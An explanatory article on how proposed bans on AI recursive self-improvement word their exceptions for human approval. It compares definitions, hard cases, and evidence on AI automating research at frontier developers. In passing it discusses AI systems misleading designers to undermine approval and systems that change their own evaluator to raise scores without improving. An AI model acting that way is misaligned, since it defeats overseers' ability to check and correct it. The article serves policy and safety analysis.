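# Human approval as an exception in proposed bans on AI self-improvement

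## The approval clause and where it came from

An approval clause is the part of a proposed ban on AI self-improvement that exempts any improvement a human has approved. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains an early version, which later campaigners cite. In it, a group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 declared that no AI system should have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a series of meetings at which senior researchers from several countries try to agree on how to reduce the gravest risks from AI.

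Proposed bans on AI self-improvement are aimed at recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Definitions differ on how much human involvement the loop may include. Supporters of a ban fear that AI in such a loop would improve faster than anyone could understand or correct it. More than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders voiced the same fear on July 29, 2026, warning that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. A company that automates its research does so on purpose, so somebody there has presumably approved it. How much a ban would forbid therefore depends heavily on how it words the exception for human approval.

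### The Beijing statement

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organization FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on March 10 and 11. IDAIS lists 25 signatories. Three of them, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying also signed. A few signatories came from industry, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese companies. The list includes nobody with a post at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the leading Western developers.

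The signatories called their limit on copying and improvement a "red line" and drew four others. No AI system should act to increase its own power unduly, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. It also should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

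Only the limit on copying and improvement has an approval clause. An AI that helped a government with a biological weapon would breach the limits even if the government approved. The signatories therefore seem to have thought of self-improvement, unlike weapons design, as something people might properly choose to allow. The limit on deception also bears on the clause, though the signatories did not draw the connection. People approve an improvement based on what they believe about the system, so a system that can mislead its designers can undermine their approval.

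The limit also covers more than the phrase "improve itself" suggests. The signatories specified that it includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the ban applies when a company uses its current model to help train the next one. Without those words, a developer could have argued that the current model had not improved *itself*, since nothing in it changes.

The signatories relied mainly on governments for enforcement. They wanted countries to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that each government could see the most advanced AI within its borders and stop the spread of dangerous models. National rules would follow a common global standard, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Multilateral institutions would enforce the red lines. Developers would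 have to show that their systems will not cross a red line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

None of this provides a procedure for approval. A government can learn from a register that a training run exists, but not whether anyone agreed to what an AI system did in preparing that run. The exception also complicates the burden of proof a little. To show that a system will never improve itself *without approval*, a developer has to prove something about its own office procedures as well as the software.

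The exception began to change within days. FAR.AI's account of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reported that the scientists wanted to prohibit systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". This wording replaces the approval clause with "autonomously", which is a different test. "Autonomously" describes how the AI works, while approval is something a person did, possibly long before. An AI system that spends a month redesigning its successor under a single signed authorization has explicit approval, so the approval clause would permit it, but on most readings it is also acting autonomously, so the later wording would prohibit it.

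### How developers build a model, and where AI can do the work

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The core of such a model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A California State Assembly committee explains training as a process in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and what occurs. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the developer does this with a very large body of text, code and other data.

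Further training, or post-training, comes next. The developer gives the model tasks, rewards good results and shapes how it behaves toward users. A growing share of the gain in ability comes from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. The developer also evaluates the model, testing what it can do and whether it does anything dangerous. Staff then use the model internally, often before the public can, and may use it for research on the next one. Release to customers comes last. In practice the stages overlap, and evaluation goes on throughout.

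AI can do work at every stage of development. For pretraining, it can filter data, write artificial training text, speed up the training code and run small experiments to choose a design. In post-training, one model can write exercises for another and grade the answers. AI can also write and run evaluation tests. The Beijing signatories recommended "automating model evaluation with appropriate human oversight", so they accepted some automation in development. Once a model is in internal use, it can do all of these jobs for its successor.

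An improvement step is one change that a person or system makes to a model, its training process or its tools to make that model or its successor more capable. A modest step might go as follows. An AI agent finds many near-identical web pages in the pretraining data, suggests removing them and writes a filter. It then trains two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and compares their scores. The model trained on the filtered data scores higher, so the agent adds the filter to the process that will produce the next large model.

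The example follows a definition from Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026). *How to govern self-improving AI* defines RSI as an AI system that "proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes" in its own workings or in the next model, with no person taking part. A person could take part in any of those four steps. A researcher might approve the idea before the agent uses any computing power on it, or study the comparison before the filter goes in. An executive might approve the next big training run, which includes the filter among many other changes, without ever hearing about the filter. Each of them could say afterwards that a human approved.

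### What later texts did with the exception

A year after the Beijing statement, members of a World Economic Forum council on AI, including Stuart Russell, published *AI red lines* (2025), which lists possible limits on AI behavior. The article cites the Beijing statement but leaves self-improvement off its list, which does include a rule that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The council members did not explain the omission. They did say that a good red line should be clear and measurable, and that a breach should be obviously unacceptable. Self-improvement arguably does badly on both counts, because people disagree about what it is and companies do something close to it every day. The members also stressed that listing a red line did not mean they advocated it, so the article is weak evidence of what they would want in a law.

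The same article separates unacceptable *uses* of AI, which are things people do, from unacceptable *behaviors*, which an AI system must avoid even when a human asks for them. This distinction fits poorly with any approval clause, because if self-copying is a forbidden behavior in that sense, a human's consent should make no difference. Yet the article's opening example is "unauthorized self-replication", which would no longer be forbidden if a human authorized it.

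The approval clause came back in September 2025, in a less prominent place. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), describes the red lines as "do-not-cross" limits, but the call itself doesn't specify any, on self-improvement or anything else. That probably helped it gather so many signatures, but it also means that signing the call was not an endorsement of an approval clause.

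The clause appears in the organizers' FAQ, which accompanies both the English text and the French one, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. One example there would prohibit systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organizers credit this to the consensus of Chinese and US scientists, but it differs from the Beijing wording. It replaces "approval and assistance" with "authorization", so a human no longer has to take part in the work. The word "significantly" allows small improvements. The example also drops the sentence about new systems of similar or greater ability, so it is again unclear whether a successor model counts.

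Other passages in these answers show how unsettled the idea was. The organizers define red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", which conflicts with an exception for authorized cases. For lethal weapons they ask for "meaningful human control and clear human accountability", but for self-improvement they ask only for explicit authorization. They add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing specific red lines and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions.

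By September 2026 the demand had changed more fundamentally. On September 14 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation by AI companies was "nowhere near sufficient", as Global Issues reported in *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). According to Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have done the work to make it safe. A week after Türk's letter, a group of national leaders and ministers endorsed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which states that AI must remain under human "direction,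 oversight and control" and does not mention self-improvement.

On September 24, three civil-society groups responded to the leaders with the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026). AI Safety Connect published it with CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety) and The Future Society, which also run the Global Call. All three groups welcomed the leaders' text and asked governments to go further and limit RSI "until it can be done safely". FAR.AI, whose project had hosted the Beijing meeting, also signed the statement.

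The new wording has no approval clause. The Beijing sentence lifts the ban if a person approves and helps, whereas the 2026 sentence keeps it in place while the process is unsafe, even if people consent. The groups complain that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and they want governments to replace those limits with a common threshold that outsiders verify. They also want developers to have to demonstrate to an independent authority that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. Auditors would set the scope of their own tests and publish freely, and governments would build the means to respond to a crisis, up to shutting systems down.

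This scheme would still require human approval, because somebody has to decide when it is safe. The obvious candidate is the authority the groups want governments to create. The 2026 statement would therefore move approval out of the company and tie it to a standard, which the groups leave to negotiation.

| Date | Text | Wording on self-improvement or self-copying | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
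| March 2024 | IDAIS statement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Human approval and human help |
| March 2024 | FAR.AI account of the meeting | "autonomously replicate, improve" | Enough human involvement that the system is not acting autonomously |
| March 2025 | World Economic Forum article | "autonomously create copies of themselves" | The same; no limit on improvement |
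| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | None | Not applicable |
| Updated 2026 | Answers accompanying the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* | "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" | Human authorization |
| September 21, 2026 | Leaders' call, President of the Republic of Finland | None; AI under human "direction, oversight and control" | Not applicable |
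| September 24, 2026 | AI Safety Connect statement | "until it can be done safely" | Safety, with an independently verified threshold |

Other campaigners have kept the word "autonomously". The declaration on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would forbid designs that let AI systems "autonomously self-improve", but it does not mention approval.

### What the wording leaves open

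Anyone who tried to enforce the Beijing sentence would first have to decide which acts it covers, since the web-page filter and a whole new model are both improvements in the plain sense of the word. Requiring approval for every filter would overwhelm the approvers, but if only new models needed approval, filters would go into use without review.

The wording requires only that the approver be human. An engineer on the project would qualify, as would the chief executive whose company profits from the result. A government official would also qualify but is not required. US legislators who have since drafted their own limits have had to decide whose approval to require.

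It is also unclear what the person approves. They might approve one improvement step before it takes effect (step approval), or approve a whole line of research once, including every step within it (programme authorization). The Beijing signatories wrote "explicit", but that doesn't settle which is meant, because a one-page authorization for a year of automated research would also be explicit.

An approval leaves no trace in a model's weights, so an inspector could not tell from the finished model whether anyone had approved the changes that produced it. The evidence would have to come from the developer's own records, and none of these texts specifies what records a developer must keep.

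## What counts as an AI system improving itself

A developer can record its approvals only if it knows which acts need one, and that depends on what self-improvement means. In a research note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, two researchers found three uses of the term recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some people apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to its further improvement, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to fully autonomous growth. The researchers decided not to use RSI as a technical term, but a legislator who wants to ban it has to define it.

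### Definitions in use

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines RSI strictly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Favaro and Clark say that this has not happened and is not inevitable. They distinguish it from a nearer future in which AI does most of the development work but people "continue to set research directions and judge results". They think the evidence points toward that nearer future, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. A ban that used their definition would still allow AI to do most of the development work under human direction.

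The *Technical primer* that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published on November 30, 2026 sets nearly the same threshold. It reserves the term RSI for full automation, "whereby no human intervention is needed", and uses the term AI R&D automation for the growing delegation that could lead there. The four-step definition by Ginns and colleagues also rules out human participation in any step.

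Ban RSI, a campaign that rallied outside Anthropic's offices in November 2026, defines self-improvement much more broadly, as "AI doing the work of building more powerful AI", with no condition about human involvement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, likewise describes AI "facilitating its own research & development process". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) goes further still, including cases in which humans do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.

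*Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the US nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, says RSI begins when a system can improve its architecture, training process or code enough to become "meaningfully more capable", and then uses the improved version to improve further. This definition doesn't mention people either, but it is narrower than Ban RSI's because the gain must be meaningful and the process must repeat. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who leads the institute's project, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Her second question suggests that safeguards should vary with the configuration. The institute reports no consensus yet on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

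Usage is not converging either. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) collects terms from 28 publications since 1965 and finds that writers never reused most of them. The collection includes two senses of RSI from Clark. In his newsletter of June 2026, the same month as the Anthropic essay, he distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the AI companies' productivity rises at a compounding rate. Prosaic RSI is roughly the nearer future that his essay does not count as RSI.

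### How each definition changes the exception

A law might define RSI as improvement without human involvement and then forbid RSI "without human approval". If approving counts as involvement, nothing can be both RSI and approved, so the approval clause exempts nothing. A developer could also avoid the ban by getting one person to sign off, because that person's involvement would mean the activity is no longer RSI.

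If signing beforehand doesn't count as involvement, the clause exempts a fully automatic loop that somebody authorized, which is what supporters of a ban fear most.

The governance scheme that Ginns and colleagues propose would always require human sign-off to create a successor model or put one into use. A developer that followed the scheme would therefore not be doing RSI as they define it, because a person would take part in integrating the changes. This matters little for voluntary safeguards, but under a statute, a company that obeyed the sign-off rule might escape every other duty attached to RSI.

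The British institute's wording avoids part of the problem, perhaps by accident, because its test is whether human intervention is *needed*, and an unnecessary signature doesn't affect that. Favaro and Clark similarly describe a system "capable of" building its successor, and approval doesn't change what a system can do. But under either wording, an inspector would have to judge what would happen if the people left. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's milestones, included in Cunningham's collection, show how much room this leaves for interpretation. "Adequacy" is the first point at which machines could keep a field going alone, however badly. At "parity", removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would, and at "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. Once a system reached adequacy, "no human intervention is needed" could describe it, though that might be long before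 any company wanted to run it without people.

Under a broad definition the approval clause has the opposite problem, because it alone determines which research is allowed. Ban RSI's organizers accept that AI already helps to build AI, and call the difference "a matter of degree". A law that used their definition and added an approval clause would forbid current research at every frontier developer, except what someone had approved. Its effect would therefore depend on who approves research and on what basis. The campaign doesn't propose such a clause; it would limit how capable the AI that does the research may be.

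A drafter could also state directly where the people have to be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks for this, on the ground that a claim about autonomous improvement means little until someone specifies "the degree and location of human involvement". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, offer a way to do so. They surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them partly by who checks the improvement:

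- With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change.
- With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test score picks the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide on deployment.
- In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes, and nobody reviews them.

Nearly all the surveyed papers describe work with a human on the loop. Strict definitions of RSI exclude this work and broad ones include it, so its legality depends more than any other work's on which definition the drafter chooses. The survey covers only published research, so it can't show how common such work is inside frontier developers.

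### Whose "self"

The word "self" suggests a program altering its own workings. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, traces this early meaning to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularized the term and who in 2008 described an AI "rewriting your own source code in RAM". Lermen points out that current models have no special insight into their own workings. An AI doing research mostly curates data and tunes settings, much as a human researcher does, and often works on a different system. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, calls this "easy RSI" and uses "hard RSI" for an AI that redesigns itself while keeping the same memories and goals. A ban on hard RSI alone would not cover today's automated AI research.

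Most of the recent definitions therefore include the successor model. Suppose, though, that one developer rents a rival's model and has it design the developer's next system. No model has improved itself, and it is doubtful whether the new system is the rented model's "own successor". Ban RSI's definition covers this case, since the result is more powerful AI, but Anthropic's arguably doesn't. Two companies could exploit the gap by working on each other's models.

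Genewein and colleagues use "self" in "a purely structural way", meaning that the process feeds into itself, whichever model does the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly places the improvement in a research setup made up of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. If that whole setup is the "self", it includes the company's researchers, and approval from one of them looks less like an outside check.

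Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the word on other grounds in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He argues that AI agents are many instances of the same training, and that a loop needs varied inputs. A closed system tends to converge on the same few tasks, which he compares to the howl a microphone produces when placed near its own speaker. The system also needs a signal to distinguish better changes from worse ones, and at present a model can't generate signals of equal quality for every layer of its own architecture. He cites Chen and colleagues in support, who call every improvement loop "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment".

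Salvaggio's main evidence is a study from the summer of 2026. The researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had those scientists grade the results. By his account, the agents managed the engineering but did badly at the rest, and kept following approaches that had plainly failed. This is evidence against the idea that those agents could improve AI without people. It is much weaker evidence against later models doing so, or against self-improvement under broad definitions, which allow people to keep supplying the judgment.

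An experiment described in the Anthropic essay shows how little judgment people may need to supply. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models spent 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so Salvaggio could fairly say that the signal came from outside the system. But if writing a rubric once counts as human involvement, nearly every loop involves people, and the strict definitions cover almost nothing.

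### What counts as an improvement

Calling a change an improvement also requires a standard. Chen and colleagues always use "better" to mean better according to some evaluator, such as a set of tests, a human rater or another model that grades answers. A system that can change its evaluator can raise its score without getting better at anything. They therefore reserve the term "open-ended" RSI for a system that modifies both itself and the criteria by which it judges improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) has a comparable category, "evolving feedback", for methods that keep updating their own evaluation standards. None of the proposed bans treats a change to the evaluator as an improvement in its own right.

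A ban might also count only gains in capability and ignore gains in efficiency, on the theory that a cheaper model is no more dangerous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives reason to doubt this, using a growth model that Davidson and colleagues published in 2026. Let A be the efficiency of the AI, meaning how much research work a developer gets from each unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power. The total research labor is then L = C × A. The model borrows an equation from economics for how fast A rises:

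dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for the way researchers duplicate one another's work. The term β stands for how much harder new ideas become to find. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Even if the developer adds no computing power, A grows faster than exponentially whenever λ is larger than β. No single model has to become more intelligent, because the developer runs more of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Some limit would presumably stop the growth in practice, but a ban that ignored efficiency would still permit a loop that, on this model, could produce faster-than-exponential growth by itself.

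A clause that allows small improvements without approval, like the *Global Call* organizers' example, could also allow a developer to reach a large improvement that nobody had approved, by making many small changes. According to Genewein and colleagues, efficiency gains in AI have come largely from small changes that add up, with few breakthroughs.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the wording of four definitions to six things that developers or their customers do, or might soon do. Genewein and colleagues' definition would cover all six, as long as the result helps with further AI research.

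| Case | Anthropic | Ginns and colleagues | Institute for Security and Technology | Ban RSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer accepts AI-written code | No | No, if accepting it counts as involvement | Only if the model becomes meaningfully more capable and then improves further | Yes, to a degree |
| AI searches for a better training recipe and a person picks the winner | No | No; a person evaluates | Yes, on the same two conditions | Yes |
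| Agents train a successor overnight | Only if they also designed it and nobody directed them | Yes, unless a person proposed the changes or decides whether to adopt the result | Yes, if the successor goes on to improve further | Yes |
| A deployed agent rewrites its tools and memory | No; there is no successor | Yes, if tools and memory are part of the system "itself" | Perhaps for tools, which are code; probably not for memory | Unclear |
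| AI speeds up the chips or code used in training | No | Not for chips; for code, only if no person takes part | Perhaps for code; probably not for chips | Probably, if more powerful models result |
| Safety research also raises capability | No, while people set the direction | Only if no person takes part | Yes, on the same two conditions | Yes |

Accepting code can be hard to classify because an engineer can do it without reading the code, though most people would call it ordinary software work. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws, and human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code. If the engineer only clicks a button after the automated reviewer has passed the code, AI has done the evaluating, and whether this meets the strict definition depends on whether the click counts as involvement.

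Developers already use software to search for training recipes. Genewein and colleagues list two such methods, neural architecture search and automated tuning of training settings, among the weak loops arguably at work now. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a three-level scheme from 2015 by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification, which need not improve anything. The middle level, weak recursive self-improvement (RSI), includes architecture search and improves performance inside a fixed framework, so its returns diminish. The highest level, strong RSI, improves the ability to improve. Yampolskiy defines these levels without reference to people. A ban on strong RSI alone would allow the recipe search, whether a person or software chose the final recipe, but an inspector would have to recognize when a change to the training process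 had made later improvements easier.

Whether the overnight run counts depends on what people do before and after it. If an engineer sets the goal before going home, the agents are arguably not acting "fully autonomously", since Favaro and Clark treat setting the direction as a real human role. If the new model isn't used until someone decides to adopt it, a person has taken part in the integration. The strict definitions clearly cover the run only if the agents chose the direction and the successor starts work before anybody returns.

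Read literally, the definition by Ginns and colleagues covers trivial changes that a deployed agent makes to itself, but leaves out a vast research program in which one person approves each new model. An agent can edit its "harness", which is Chen and colleagues' term for everything around a model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools and stored memory. These edits can accumulate indefinitely while the model's weights stay the same. For example, an agent that books travel for a customer might notice that one website always fails and save a note to try another first. It would then have proposed, implemented, evaluated and integrated a change to itself with no person involved. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) would also count the note, since its definition of RSI requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and build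 on them.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. Local improvement disappears when the task ends, while persistent adaptation carries over into later tasks, as the travel agent's note does. Recursive development alters the procedures that generate, judge or admit future changes. A ban could cover only recursive development, which would permit the note but prohibit an agent from rewriting its own rule about which notes to keep.

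AI can also improve the code and chips used to train a model without changing the model's design. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures do not translate into real training speedups, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. Still, faster training code lets a developer run more experiments on the same computers. Better chips also allow more experiments, and Genewein and colleagues include chip design in even their narrowest account of RSI. A chip designer may never train a frontier model, so a ban that applies only to frontier developers would not cover its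 work.

Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because the same result can serve both. The 800-hour Anthropic project tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The agents' score measured how well the strong model performed after weak supervision, from zero (no better than the weak supervisor) to 100 percent (as good as a strong model trained on correct answers). Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week, and the agents reached 97 percent. A method that scores well gets more ability out of a model with worse training data, so it would presumably help someone who cared only about capability. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, which limits its value for both safety and capability so far.

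Ban RSI would allow people to use powerful AI for safety research "in ways that clearly don't make it more powerful". The supervision project probably wouldn't qualify, even though a safety team ran it for safety reasons. A looser exemption, based on the researchers' intent, would allow it, but would also allow any capability project whose managers described it as safety work.

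## How much of AI research AI now does, and what people still decide

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. AI's role grew steeply at both companies during 2026, and both say people still choose the direction of the work. An approval rule would have to work in companies where a fairly small staff directs a great deal of AI labor.

### What the developers are aiming for

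In autumn 2025, OpenAI set out to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It declared that goal met on September 6 in *Research acceleration* (2026), and is now working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company judged its own success, and its published data support only part of the claim. Agents succeeded at the work researchers gave them more often in July than in January. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is consistent with "human direction", but it is weak evidence that the system can handle work lasting several days.

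OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision too. It says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely, and that rapid RSI is not necessarily something it should pursue.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend more than a plan and gives no target date. Favaro and Clark say the company is handing Claude a growing share of development because this speeds up the work. They expect engineers to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing it. One employee they quote had already written no code for about five months.

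### Code, tasks and agent hours

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. Company leaders who also count scripts and experimental code put the share at 90 percent or more. The 80 percent figure therefore probably understates AI's share of the code, but it is a poor guide to AI's share of the research, since a lot of code may matter very little.

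The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In its March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Claude Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Others doubt it more strongly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, calls a fourfold gain very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, if it means that AI helps as much as every employee working four times as many hours, including time spent in meetings and thinking. In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the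 small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time. If every piece of code still needed as much other work as before, code output could at most double, even if coding took no time. Code output rose eightfold, so researchers must have avoided some of the other work. Under a common economic assumption (a Cobb-Douglas production function), research output would then rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

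This works only if a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. One reader objected that developers now try out more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. Redwood Research had guessed in October 2025 that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with his assumptions.

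In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure, tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. The company rated the work on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, where Ho (2026) had proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

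*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of Claude's involvement. In August, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent. None of the work reached level 5.

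An obvious weakness of the method is that Claude graded Claude. It also relies on written records, so it may miss work that researchers do in their heads, such as figuring out on a walk why an experiment failed. The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change, since many tasks could have been just below level 4 in February and needed only a small improvement to reach it. Still, it would be hard to explain the whole rise that way.

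According to OpenAI's measurements, by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and warns that it does not establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. Several agents can run at once, and the total includes subagents that other agents started. It also counts running time equally whether or not the work succeeds.

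Spending rose even faster. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $14 worth of AI a day in late March and more than $600 in mid-August. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these figures come from the companies. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited those in Anthropic's essay, which appeared days after the company filed to go public. METR later published an outside assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5.

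Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes how METR made the estimate. From mid-August to late October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

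The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores on one scale. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years' progress at the earlier pace in one year. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

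When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The tests also suit the newest models poorly, because those models already get close to full marks on many of them.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgment to "most" of the METR staff who did the work, so some apparently disagreed.

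METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI helped in late 2025. The 80 percent is a share of the *extra* speed, not the share of research that AI does. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this estimate implies that without AI's contribution the company would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before.

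METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions, without any human help, to the parts of model training that matter most, though METR heard from researchers of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. So Anthropic had not reached RSI in the strict sense by October, even though AI had probably caused most of a large acceleration.

Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The public version lacks key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

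The redactions matter most for predicting future progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. If so, anyone judging the pace from released products would probably notice a change late.

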